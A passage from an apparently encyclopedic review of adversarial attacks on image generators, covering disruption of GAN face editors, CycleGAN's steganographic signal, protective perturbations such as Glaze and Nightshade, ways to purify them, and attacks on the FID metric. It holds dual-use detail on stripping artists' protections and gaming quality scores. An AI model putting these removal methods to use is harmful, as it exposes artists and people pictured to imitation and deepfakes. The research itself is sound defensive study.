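By that measure, their own perturbation disrupted 99.9% of the outputs of AGGAN, another face editor with attention masks, so masks do not make a system immune. The masks may still limit the damage. A detector meant to recognise live faces accepted 56% of AGGAN's disrupted outputs with high confidence, compared with 21% of StarGAN's.

GANimation also resisted partly because the attack ran for too few steps. At the same budget, PGD disrupted 30.4% of its outputs in 20 steps and 68.7% in the later test with 80.

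The loss function and the training data seem to matter as well. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked 16 networks that turn one image into another, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The clearest comparison is between SRResNet and SRGAN, which both enlarge photographs and have the same structure. Only SRGAN is trained with a GAN loss, and the attack damaged its output more. Choi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained to draw sharp textures also sharpens the perturbation. Networks trained to remove noise were hardly affected, probably because they remove much of the perturbation too.

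Three pairs of CycleGANs with identical structures also differed in vulnerability. The apple-to-orange model was the least vulnerable and the horse-to-zebra model the most. The proposed explanation is that the apple-to-orange model mainly recolours red regions, so fewer details of the input affect its output. This fits the examples, but nobody varied the complexity of the task while holding everything else fixed.

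Architecture also limits attacks made without access to the target. *Adaptive Equilibrium* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on StarGAN alone still worked well on AGGAN, a face editor with a similar architecture, but that older methods transferred poorly to HiSD, which is built differently. An attacker can instead query the target directly. In *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) disrupted StarGAN and GANimation this way, and cut queries by 30% by reusing what had worked on earlier images.

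### Blurring and adversarial training

The operator of a translation GAN can blur each photograph before translating it, or train the networks on disturbed photographs. Ruiz and colleagues tested both on StarGAN. Their adversarial training replaces the usual GAN objective with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x+\eta_1)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\left[\log\big(1 - D(G(x+\eta_2, c)+\eta_3)\big)\right]$$

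The perturbation η₂ trains the generator to cope with hostile photographs, while η₁ and η₃ do the same for the discriminator. In the simpler version, which protects only the generator, η₁ and η₃ are zero. The training perturbations came from ten steps of PGD with ε = 0.1, twice the budget in the test:

| Defence | Disrupted by one step | Disrupted by ten steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
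| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial training, generator only | 15.6% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, both networks | 17.2% | 87.6% |
| Generator only, with blur | 21.6% | 61.2% |
| Both networks, with blur | 10.4% | 37.2% |

No single defence stopped PGD. The best combination still let through more than a third of the attacks, but the damage was much milder, with the average distance falling from 0.98 to 0.06. The training objective rewards a realistic picture from a disturbed photograph, even if it differs from the picture the clean photograph would give. A term that penalised the distance between G(x + η) and G(x) would address the disruption more directly.

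In these tests the attacker knew the exact blur and calculated the gradient through it. Blur is a much better defense against an attacker who knows the network but not the blur, and a mild blur can cancel a perturbation without doing much damage to the translation. Ruiz and colleagues countered this by using a different type or strength of blur at each step of the attack, just as their iterative attack switches between edits. The resulting perturbations survived many kinds of blur. They worked about as well as those from an existing method that averages over all the blurs at every step, and took a fraction of the computation.

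Defences can also degrade the output for clean images. A classifier can usually still recognise a slightly compressed photograph, but an image-translation network's output will also lack the detail lost in compression. In tests by Choi, Zhang and colleagues, JPEG compression weakened attacks the most but also did the most harm to results on clean images. Adversarial training reduced quality less, but attacks still caused clearly visible damage.

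Repairing the photograph selectively can work better. The MagDR method (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) checks the output for signs of disruption, such as changes outside the part of the face that the edit should affect. If it finds any, it tries different combinations of image-restoration methods on the input until the signs fade. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the normal output, MagDR scored 0.88, compared with 0.69 for adversarial training with blur and 0.82 for JPEG compression alone. A GAN's operator could therefore use MagDR to weaken a perturbation that someone added to protect a portrait.

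### The photograph hidden in the map

CycleGAN's own training produces a similar perturbation without any attacker. Let F turn aerial photographs into maps and G turn maps into aerial photographs. The penalty for imperfect reconstruction, called the cycle-consistency loss, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(F(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\|F(G(y)) - y\|_1$$

The first term requires details that an ordinary map does not contain, such as the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Yet Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the reconstructed photographs reproduced these details almost perfectly. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although the intermediate map showed the roof as plain grey.

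The map contained the missing details as a faint, fine-grained signal, which became visible when Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so raising each by either zero or one brightness level could store about 25 kilobytes, enough for a compressed copy of the photograph.

Chu and colleagues located the signal by adding noise to the map. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies little between neighbouring pixels, had hardly any effect. G was therefore relying mainly on the fine-grained signal and much less on the map's visible roads and buildings.

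They then used gradient descent to search for a map y that would make G produce a chosen photograph x*:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y}\; \|G(y) - x^*\|$$

Starting from almost any map, they found a version that looked unchanged but made G produce the chosen photograph. The objective of this search has the same form as the first term of the cycle-consistency loss, except that in the loss F supplies the map. Training F therefore amounts to training it to make adversarial examples for G, and the same loss also trains G to respond to them. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to produce the chosen photograph.

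*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a network meeting its training objective without learning the intended translation. This behavior also leaves CycleGAN open to outside attackers, but the cycle-consistency loss cannot be the only cause of fragile translation. The pix2pixHD network learns from matched pairs without that loss, yet iterated attacks disrupted all its outputs. GANimation, which is trained with a cycle-consistency loss, resisted the attacks best.

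### Removing the hidden signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, call the hidden signal a self-adversarial attack and tested two remedies. The simpler one adds random noise Δ to the map during training, before G reconstructs the photograph:

$$\|G(F(x) + \Delta) - x\|_1$$

On the map data, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, a signal that raises values by zero or one level could carry at most about 75 bytes per image with this noise, compared with 25 kilobytes without it. To hide more, F would have to make the signal so strong that the discriminator might detect it.

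The other remedy is an extra "guess" discriminator. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a fake version of the same scene, which makes a faint signal hard to detect. The guess discriminator receives the original photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the fake.

To measure how much G relied on hidden information, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced every colour in the translated map with the nearest colour found in real maps. This wipes out faint signals. They then recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. They also added noise of various strengths to the map and measured how far the reconstruction moved. Overlap is the area shared by the translated and correct regions divided by the area that either covers:

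| Data and measure | CycleGAN | With noise | With guess discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game: reliance on hidden signal (lower is better) | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Video game: sensitivity to noise (lower is better) | 447 | 94 | 213 |
| Video game: overlap (higher is better) | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| Aerial photographs: reliance on hidden signal | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Aerial photographs: sensitivity to noise | 251 | 222 | 235 |
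| Aerial photographs: overlap | 0.175 | 0.187 | 0.184 |

(The video-game task turns frames from a driving game into maps of labelled regions.)

Both remedies made the reconstructions depend much less on hidden information, but the translations improved only a little. For comparison, a network trained on matched pairs reached an overlap of 0.337 on the game frames and 0.234 on the aerial photographs. With the guess discriminator, some information about road markings was still hidden in the translations. On aerial photographs, sensitivity to noise fell by only 12% with added noise and 6% with the guess discriminator.

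Most of these networks differed in more than the remedy. On the game frames, both defended versions also gave the cycle-consistency loss a lower weight. Lowering the weight without a remedy made the translations unreliable, so the change in weight is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. On aerial photographs, the network with the noise remedy kept the original weights, and its reliance on hidden information still fell by 44%.

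Self-adversarial signals also appeared when the translation didn't require hiding information. In one test, CycleGAN replaced one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose, so each picture had exactly one correct counterpart. Adding noise during training still reduced the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2.

Bashkirova and colleagues tested sensitivity to random noise, not to perturbations that an attacker calculates from the gradient. In *Deep Image Destruction*, random noise damaged the output about as much as it damaged the input, while calculated perturbations usually damaged the output far more. The remedies may therefore give little protection against attacks like those of Ruiz and colleagues.

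Later researchers have treated the hidden signal mainly as a problem of image quality. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes it with a filter that blocks fine detail, and the resulting synthetic microscope images were better for training a network to outline cell nuclei. *StegoGAN* (2024) instead uses the signal to identify kinds of objects that appear in only one of the two image collections, since only hidden information can carry such objects through the cycle. It separates out this content to keep the generator from inventing such objects in its translations.

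## Do protective perturbations shield portraits and artwork in practice?

A protective perturbation is a faint change to a picture, added before publication and meant to make generative models fail when they edit or imitate it. It can work well if its maker knows which generator others will use and the file reaches that generator unaltered. Tests from 2024 to 2026 show that most perturbations lose much of their effect on a different generator, or after ordinary compression, resizing or blurring.

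Ruiz and colleagues showed that a barely visible change to a portrait can make StarGAN return a ruined face, so the person pictured can add that change as a defence before sharing the portrait. The protection depends on keeping the original private, which leaves portraits already online exposed. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* that anyone who has the clean photograph can edit that instead.

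### From one generator to many

The earliest method computes a new perturbation for every photograph and needs full access to the generator. CMUA, from Huang, Wang and colleagues, looks for a single perturbation δ that works on any face and on several GANs at once. In simplified form, its goal is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(G_k(x+\delta),\, G_k(x)\big)$$

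where G₁, G₂ and so on are the GANs, and L is again the distance between outputs. Once someone has computed δ, adding it to another photograph takes almost no time. But δ cannot be fitted to a particular face, and a pattern that is the same in every picture should be easier for an opponent to learn.

*Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) reports that repair methods such as MagDR could easily remove earlier perturbations. Anti-Forgery (2022) was a response to these methods. It converts the photograph to the Lab colour space, which separates lightness from two colour channels, and changes only the colours because people notice small, fine-grained changes in colour less than changes in brightness.

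Both methods still need the generators' gradients, which commercial services rarely reveal. Black-box methods use a substitute. One early method trained its own face-editing network and computed perturbations on that, and a later one used a network that reconstructs faces. NullSwap (2025) leaves the generator out altogether. It trains a network r to produce the protected portrait by minimising

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{recon}}\big(r(x), x\big) - \lambda_2 L_{\text{ID}}\big(r(x), x\big)$$

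The first term keeps the portrait looking like the original. The second moves its features, as measured by a face-recognition network, away from those of the person shown. A face-swapping system that relies on similar features then draws a face that no longer matches that person.

### Seven defences and eight generators

Researchers had tested these methods on different generators and with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a common benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Their main test uses celebrity portraits at 256 × 256 pixels and compares seven defences:

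- **PGD** maximises the change in the output and makes no allowance for later processing.
- **Disrupting**, the method of Ruiz and colleagues, includes blur in the calculation.
- **DF-RAP** includes an approximation of JPEG compression.
- **Anti-Forgery** changes only the colour channels.
- **Latent Attack** targets the generator's internal code for the photograph instead of the finished output.
- **SCOL** and **NullSwap** use trained networks to disguise identity, without access to the target generator.

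Three of the eight generators, StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE, edit attributes such as age or hair. The other five put one person's face on a picture of someone else.

The benchmark measures disruption in four ways. Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the outputs from the protected and unprotected portraits. The perceptual measure LPIPS compares the same two outputs, and BRISQUE rates visible flaws in a single picture. The fourth is a new identity score:

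$$\mathrm{CIDR} = 1 - \frac{d\big(x,\, G(x)\big)}{d\big(x,\, G(x_{\text{protected}})\big)}$$

Here d is the distance between two faces in the feature space of a face-recognition network. The division is needed because generators change a face somewhat even without a perturbation. If an ordinary edit is 0.3 away from the original and an edit of the protected portrait is 0.6 away, the score is 0.5. If the perturbation adds no distance, the score is 0.

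For three of the defences, the results were as follows (higher means more disruption):

| Generator | Type | Pixel error, PGD | Pixel error, Anti-Forgery | Pixel error, NullSwap | Identity, PGD | Identity, Anti-Forgery | Identity, NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | GAN | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| StyleCLIP | GAN | 5.41 | 0.80 | 0.011 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
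| pSp-mix | GAN | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| SimSwap | Autoencoder | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| BlendFace | Autoencoder | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| DiffAE | Diffusion | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| DiffSwap | Diffusion | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| DiffFace | Diffusion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

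(A few extreme outputs inflate PGD's average on StyleCLIP.)

PGD had the best average rank over the four measures on five of the eight generators. By Ruiz and colleagues' pixel-error threshold of 0.05, it disrupted every output of the three GANs, but only 54% of BlendFace's and 33% of SimSwap's. Disrupting and DF-RAP were much weaker than PGD on StarGAN, with pixel errors of 0.30 and 0.27.

PGD and Anti-Forgery had almost no effect on the two diffusion face-swappers. Baek and colleagues think that repeated denoising gradually removes the perturbation. When they increased DiffAE's denoising steps from 10 to 20 and then 200, PGD's pixel error fell from 0.120 to 0.038 and then 0.019. More steps also make the gradient harder to follow, which could also explain the drop, and the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Latent Attack, SCOL and NullSwap did better because they interfere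 with how the generator processes the source face. Latent Attack had the highest identity scores on both face-swappers, 0.27 on DiffSwap and 0.69 on DiffFace.

### A damaged picture can still show the right person

Image-quality and identity measures often give conflicting results. NullSwap hardly changes the pixels of DiffAE's output, but the face no longer matches the person well. It would therefore appear useless in a test that measured only pixel error. Anti-Forgery changes pSp-mix's output considerably but leaves the identity mostly intact. Someone who fears a convincing fake of themselves needs the output not to resemble them, or to be so obviously damaged that nobody believes it.

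The usual identity measure can also mislead. On DiffAE, Latent Attack had the best result of all seven defences by this measure, a distance of 0.51, but its calibrated score was only 0.01. Baek and colleagues explain that most of the damage was in the background and the face was largely preserved.

The defences also differ in how much they alter the published portrait. For StarGAN, the reported errors correspond to a typical change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255 for Anti-Forgery, 5 for PGD, 8 for NullSwap and 32 for SCOL. SCOL therefore achieves its results by distorting the portrait much more, with a structural similarity to the original of only 0.58, where 1 means identical. NullSwap's identity scores also need caution. Its training moves the published portrait away from the person's features, so some of the identity loss may be present before any generator processes the picture.

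### High scores that do not carry over

Baek and colleagues conclude that peak performance on a known generator often signals overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of one network. They tested this by computing PGD on one generator and trying the protected portraits on others. They also tested CMUA, computed on DiffAE and SimSwap together:

| Pixel error on | PGD made for this generator | PGD made for DiffAE | CMUA |
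|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.37 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.41 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| pSp-mix | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| BlendFace | 0.059 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

CMUA did better than single-generator PGD on all four unfamiliar generators, and Baek and colleagues recommend such combined methods. The gains were small in absolute terms, however, and only StarGAN's average error exceeded the 0.05 threshold. CMUA did much worse than PGD on familiar generators, although Baek and colleagues describe the difference as slight. Pixel error fell by 82% on DiffAE, from 0.119 to 0.021, and by 74% on SimSwap, from 0.044 to 0.012.

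The benchmark's summary scores for transfer can overstate how well protection carries over. They are higher, at about 0.3 to 0.7, where 1 would mean no loss, but they average in BRISQUE, which is well above zero even for nearly undisturbed pictures. StarGAN's output has a BRISQUE score of 18 with NullSwap, which hardly changes it, and 36 with PGD. A perturbation that failed completely could therefore still score about 0.5 on the BRISQUE part of the average.

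### Compression, resizing and blur

A portrait rarely reaches a generator as the exact file its owner protected, because websites compress and resize uploads and people share screenshots. In the benchmark, saving portraits as JPEGs at quality 70 cut the pixel error that PGD caused on StarGAN from 1.37 to 0.002. Anti-Forgery's fell from 1.62 to 0.002, probably because the method relies on people's weak perception of fine colour detail, and JPEG discards much of that detail. DF-RAP caused the smallest error of the three before compression, 0.27, but the largest after it, 0.11.

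NullSwap's identity score on StarGAN stayed at 0.28 after the same compression. Its changes are larger and target features of the face that compression is meant to preserve. However, a high robustness score does not always mean good protection. Anti-Forgery had a perfect score on DiffFace, but it had barely disrupted the output even before processing. The scores of about 0.44 for several defences on DiffSwap are misleadingly low. They average in BRISQUE values that are positive before processing and negative afterwards, which looks like a sign error. With a different set of portraits, PGD's robustness score on DiffSwap was 0.95.

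Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, tested 30 kinds of processing, including noise, blur, compression, cropping and changes of colour. The standard way to prepare for them is called expectation over transformation (EOT). It computes a perturbation that works on average over randomly chosen transformations t:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L\big(G(t(x+\delta)),\, G(x)\big)\right]$$

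Yao and colleagues first prepared perturbations to withstand one transformation at a time. Perturbations prepared for noise also worked against other kinds of noise, but blur removed nearly all their protection. Preparing for box blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, also helped against noise and colour changes, while preparing for hue changes barely helped against any transformation. Choosing all transformations equally often when preparing a perturbation therefore wastes effort on some and neglects others.

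Their method, EOLT, trains a separate network to choose the transformations for each portrait. It tries different choices and favours those that lead to more disruption on a validation set. They tested it on SimSwap with 1,000 pairs of faces and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which is about 6 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1 and 13 if they run from 0 to 1. The table shows how closely the swapped face matched the person in the protected portrait (lower is better protection):

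| Perturbation | No processing | After blur | Average over all processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.529 | 0.482 |
| PGD | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.360 |
| DF-RAP | 0.284 | 0.489 | 0.375 |
| EOT, equal choice | 0.304 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| EOLT, learned choice | 0.181 | 0.234 | 0.238 |

The strength of the processing matters as much as its type. Blur removed about 98% of PGD's effect. In the benchmark, the mildest blur left PGD's pixel error almost unchanged, while a stronger one cut it from 1.37 to 0.06 on StarGAN.

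EOLT also avoids the trade-off that Baek and colleagues call inevitable, since it beat PGD even on unprocessed portraits. It kept much of its advantage on categories of transformation it had not prepared for, with a similarity of 0.28 compared with 0.34 for PGD. But Yao and colleagues assumed full access to the face-swapping model throughout, so the results do not show that the protection would work on an unknown model.

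### Several ordinary steps in a row

Real files often go through more than one kind of processing. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, compressed 100 protected portraits as JPEGs at quality 75 and then halved their width and height. They compared edits of these portraits with edits of clean ones, using structural similarity. A value near 1 means that the protection had little effect:

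| Defence | Generator type | Before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | GAN | 0.513 | 0.881 |
| Anti-Forgery | GAN | 0.842 | 0.892 |
| FaceLock | Diffusion | 0.520 | 0.602 |
| FaceShield | Diffusion | 0.871 | 0.884 |

DF-RAP almost stopped working after processing, although it was designed to withstand compression. FaceLock kept most of its effect, so the conclusion that existing defences struggle applies to some more than others. FaceShield had little effect on this measure before or after processing.

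The figure for Anti-Forgery conflicts with the benchmark. Sun and colleagues found that, before any processing, StarGAN's edits were still quite similar to normal ones, at 0.842, while Baek and colleagues measured only 0.116, which means severe disruption. The two studies agree much better on DF-RAP, at 0.513 and 0.483. Different settings for Anti-Forgery could explain the gap, but it shows how much a method's apparent effectiveness can depend on who tests it.

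Sun and colleagues also tested systems that turn a portrait into a talking video. Silencer-I, a defence designed for this use, reduced the videos' similarity to normal ones to 0.469. After compression and resizing, the similarity rose to 0.697 and the error in lip movements halved.

Someone who wants to remove the protection can also use purification, which processes a picture specifically to erase a perturbation. Sun and colleagues combined ordinary processing with existing image-restoration models. Their method needs no training and takes about 1.3 seconds per picture, compared with 17 to 408 seconds for three methods based on diffusion models. It raised the similarity for FaceLock to 0.712, so even this defence lost part of its remaining effect. For DF-RAP it reached 0.876, no better than compression and resizing alone, which had already removed most of the protection.

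### Cloaks for artwork

Artists face a different problem, which is that someone can fine-tune an image generator on their pictures and then produce new ones in the same style. The tools against this mostly target text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, so their results are not direct evidence about GANs. These tools also perturb the picture, but they try to disrupt what a model learns from it rather than what the model does to it.

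Glaze, from researchers at the University of Chicago, tries to make a model learn the wrong style. According to the Glaze project's website, a realistic charcoal portrait might look unchanged to people but resemble a modern abstract painting to a model. In outline, the tool first makes a copy x_T of the artwork in another style, then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) < p$$

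Φ is the part of the model that converts a picture into features, and p limits how different the protected artwork may look. A model fine-tuned on the protected artwork should associate the artist's name with the features of the other style.

Nightshade, from the same group, is a form of data poisoning. According to *GLEAN* (2024), it is meant to make pictures that appear to match their captions but have very different features, so a picture captioned "dog" could look like a dog to people but have the features of a cat. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a way to discourage companies from collecting pictures against their owners' wishes. It suggests that Disney might protect its pictures of Cinderella this way, and argues that a few poisoned samples can be enough.

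Many artists have adopted these tools. *Glaze* (2023) reported more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023. Two years later, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) put the total for both tools at almost nine million.

### Independent tests and the developers' replies

*Glaze* acknowledged that future methods could defeat the tool, and that a style can still be copied from artworks collected before the tool's release. According to the Glaze website, it also offers little or no protection for styles that a model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's.

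IMPRESS, a purification method published in 2023, was an early challenge to these protections. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran its code and found that it had a limited effect for artists who were not already famous. Fame matters because a model originally trained on an artist's work may not need the protected pictures to imitate it.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then tested stronger methods of removing the protection. Human annotators compared imitations based on protected art with imitations based on unprotected art. The best single method, noisy upscaling, had a median success rate of 40% across artists, whereas the original Glaze evaluation reported at most 10%. For most artists, choosing the best of four methods gave results indistinguishable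 from imitations of unprotected art. Fame made little difference this time, with success rates of 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary artists who barely featured in the model's training data.

In a reply on the Glaze website, the developers confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. They argued that it also destroys detail, because it replaces many of the artist's pixels with ones generated by a diffusion model. They said it does the most harm to faces, textured art and high-contrast work, while smooth, flat-coloured styles are easier to copy. They later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures than the version the developers had first tested. They also released Glaze 2.1, which they say offers stronger protection.

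The deeper disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Glaze's developers understood Hönig and colleagues to argue that it is worse than none, since artists may publish work they would otherwise have withheld. The developers replied that virus scanners and spam filters are useful without being perfect, and that artists can update their pictures as Glaze improves. This comparison is limited because an artist cannot update a picture that someone has already downloaded, whereas an updated spam filter works on every later message. Still, even a temporary obstacle can deter people who do not know how to remove it or do not want to make the effort.

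Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) made detection and removal more systematic with *LightShed*, a system that learned to recognise perturbations from pictures they had protected with the publicly available tools. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no unprotected ones. It could also remove the perturbations, and a single model worked across several tools, including Glaze.

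*Nightshade* argues that the tool still works as a "do-not-train" signal if a company detects protected pictures and leaves them out of its training data. Removing the perturbations is a greater threat than detecting them, because the company can then train on the pictures anyway. The Glaze website lists IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks but does not mention LightShed. By December 2025, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) had used LightShed, without retraining it, to study both Glaze and Nightshade.

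The developers also say that screenshots, cropping, resizing and compression do not break Glaze. The portrait studies did not test Glaze, so they provide no evidence for or against this claim. Sun and colleagues tested Mist, another tool that artists use, and found that compression and resizing raised the similarity to normal output from 0.530 to 0.649. But they tested it on talking videos, whereas artists use it to prevent imitation of their style.

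### Side effects on legitimate work

A perturbation affects the generator in the same way whether or not the user has permission to use the image. A client with the photographer's permission to retouch a protected portrait might still get smeared skin or strange colours. An artist who trains a model on their own protected portfolio could teach it the wrong style. If the files aren't labelled as protected, either of them might blame the software. Keeping an unprotected original avoids the problem for the owner but not for a colleague who receives only the published copy.

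Partly removing a perturbation could make such faults harder to explain. Sun and colleagues observed that traces can survive shrinking the image and still degrade the result. With FaceShield, compression and resizing made the edits slightly more similar to normal ones but worsened their FID from 45.6 to 51.0 and their BRISQUE score from 27.2 to 34.6. The processing itself may cause some of this decline, since compression also degrades translations of unprotected photographs.

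Protection can also make a picture look worse. The Glaze developers say that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, although version 2.0 improved this. They also say that the perturbation is easier to remove from illustrations in such styles.

The evidence for these side effects is mostly indirect. The portrait studies measured what happens when a stranger manipulates a picture, and the artwork tests measured imitation. They show that protected and compressed files can produce faulty output, but not how often designers or photographers encounter it or recognise the cause. To measure that, researchers would have to give professionals protected, compressed and untouched versions of the same pictures and record the faults in their finished work.

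## Can the scores used to judge generated images be fooled?

Most experiments on damaged GANs measure the damage with FID, and anyone who downloads a generator may check it the same way. FID relies on an image classifier, Inception-v3, so adversarial examples may be able to distort the score. A corrupted generator could then get a good score, or a sound one a bad score.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) demonstrated both kinds of error in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. Their attacks require Inception's gradient, which anyone can compute because the network's weights are public.

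### Good pictures with bad scores, and the reverse

Let f(x) be the list of 2,048 features that Inception computes for a picture x. To spoil the score of real pictures, Alfarra and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on each picture x_r, looking for the small perturbation that moves its features furthest:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x_r) - f(x_r + \delta)\|_2$$

They then computed FID between the original and altered pictures, with no generator involved. The largest ℓ∞ limit was ε = 0.01, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels.

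For the reverse attack, they started from random pixels and used 100 steps of gradient descent to imitate the features of a real picture:

$$x_g = \arg\min_{x} \|f(x) - f(x_r)\|_2$$

The results still look like random noise. Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the Inception Score, by making the classifier as unsure as possible about real pictures and very confident about noise:

| Images | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
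|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 250.7 |
| Real, attacked with ε = 0.005 | 142 | 3,013 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Real, attacked with ε = 0.01 | 473 | 7,929 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Optimised noise | 9.94 | 1.05 | 94.9 | 136.8 |

(A higher Inception Score is better.)

The altered ImageNet pictures look the same as the originals, but their FID is about 20 times that of the ruined skin-lesion generator in Jin and Li's experiment. The noise images have an FID of 1.05, lower than the 1.68 that *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports for 50,000 real validation photographs measured against the ImageNet training set. The noise images had an advantage because each one imitated a picture in the set they were compared with.

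### Why attacking single images is enough

FID depends only on the mean and covariance of each set of features, so changes to individual images could in principle cancel out. A short calculation shows when they cannot. Let D be the typical distance that the attack moves an image's features, and s the typical distance of the original features from their mean (both as root mean squares). If D is at least 2s, then

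$$(D - 2s)^2 \le \mathrm{FID} \le D^2$$

The upper limit holds for any D because FID never exceeds the average squared distance between the old and new positions. This limit explains why the noise attack works. If each noise image's features are within a distance of 1 of its real partner's features, FID cannot exceed 1.

The lower limit explains the other attack. Reflecting every image's features through the mean changes them but leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, so FID stays at zero. If the features move farther than 2s, they leave the original cloud, so their mean must shift or their spread must widen. With s = 10 and D = 50, for example, FID is between 900 and 2,500. An FID of 7,929 means the features moved by at least 89.

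### Attacking StyleGAN2 through its latent vector

Alfarra and colleagues also searched for changes to the latent vector that move the features of StyleGAN2's faces away from those of real ones. They set no limit on the change, but small steps kept the vectors close to ordinary ones. FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68, and the faces had visible artefacts. Since FID correctly reflected the worse images, this result is mainly evidence of a weakness in the generator, as are the hostile latent vectors that make it produce a chosen picture.

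Repeating the attack with truncated sampling exposed a problem with FID. Truncation replaces w, the intermediate vector that StyleGAN2 computes from z, with αw + (1 − α)w̄, where w̄ is the average of many such vectors. With α = 0.7, each face moves towards the average face, which makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. Even without an attack, this raised FID from 2.65 to about 22. After the attack, the truncated faces still looked clean but scored 34.10, slightly worse than the visibly damaged faces, which scored 31.68.

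Alfarra and colleagues conclude that FID is inconsistent, but part of the difference in scores is legitimate because FID also measures variety, which truncation reduces. An inspector cannot tell from an FID score alone whether faces are damaged or merely too similar.

### Replacing the classifier with a robust one

Their proposed repair, R-FID, keeps the formula and replaces Inception with a version that has gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. The more robust of two versions used a perturbation budget of 128 in the ℓ2 norm, probably with pixel values from 0 to 255. Its scores for altered ImageNet pictures were:

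| Change | R-FID |
|---|---|
| Attack, ε = 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Attack, ε = 0.02 | 92.1 |
| Attack, ε = 0.03 | 264.6 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 198.3 |
| Strong blur | 89.1 |

Alfarra and colleagues compare the 4.5 with FID's 7,929 and report an improvement of three orders of magnitude. That comparison is unreliable because, as Yang and colleagues point out, distances in different feature spaces can differ by orders of magnitude. It is better to compare the attack's effect on R-FID with the effect of ordinary damage. On that comparison, the repair works at ε = 0.01, where the attack raises the score less than mild random noise does. At ε = 0.03, the attack raises it more than random noise whose standard deviation is 13 times as large. An attacker therefore needs a larger perturbation, but it is still small, at about 8 brightness levels.

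The repaired score, R-FID, did better against optimised noise. In the appendix of *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra and colleagues report that when they repeated that attack on R-FID, the noise images scored 340, so they no longer scored like photographs.

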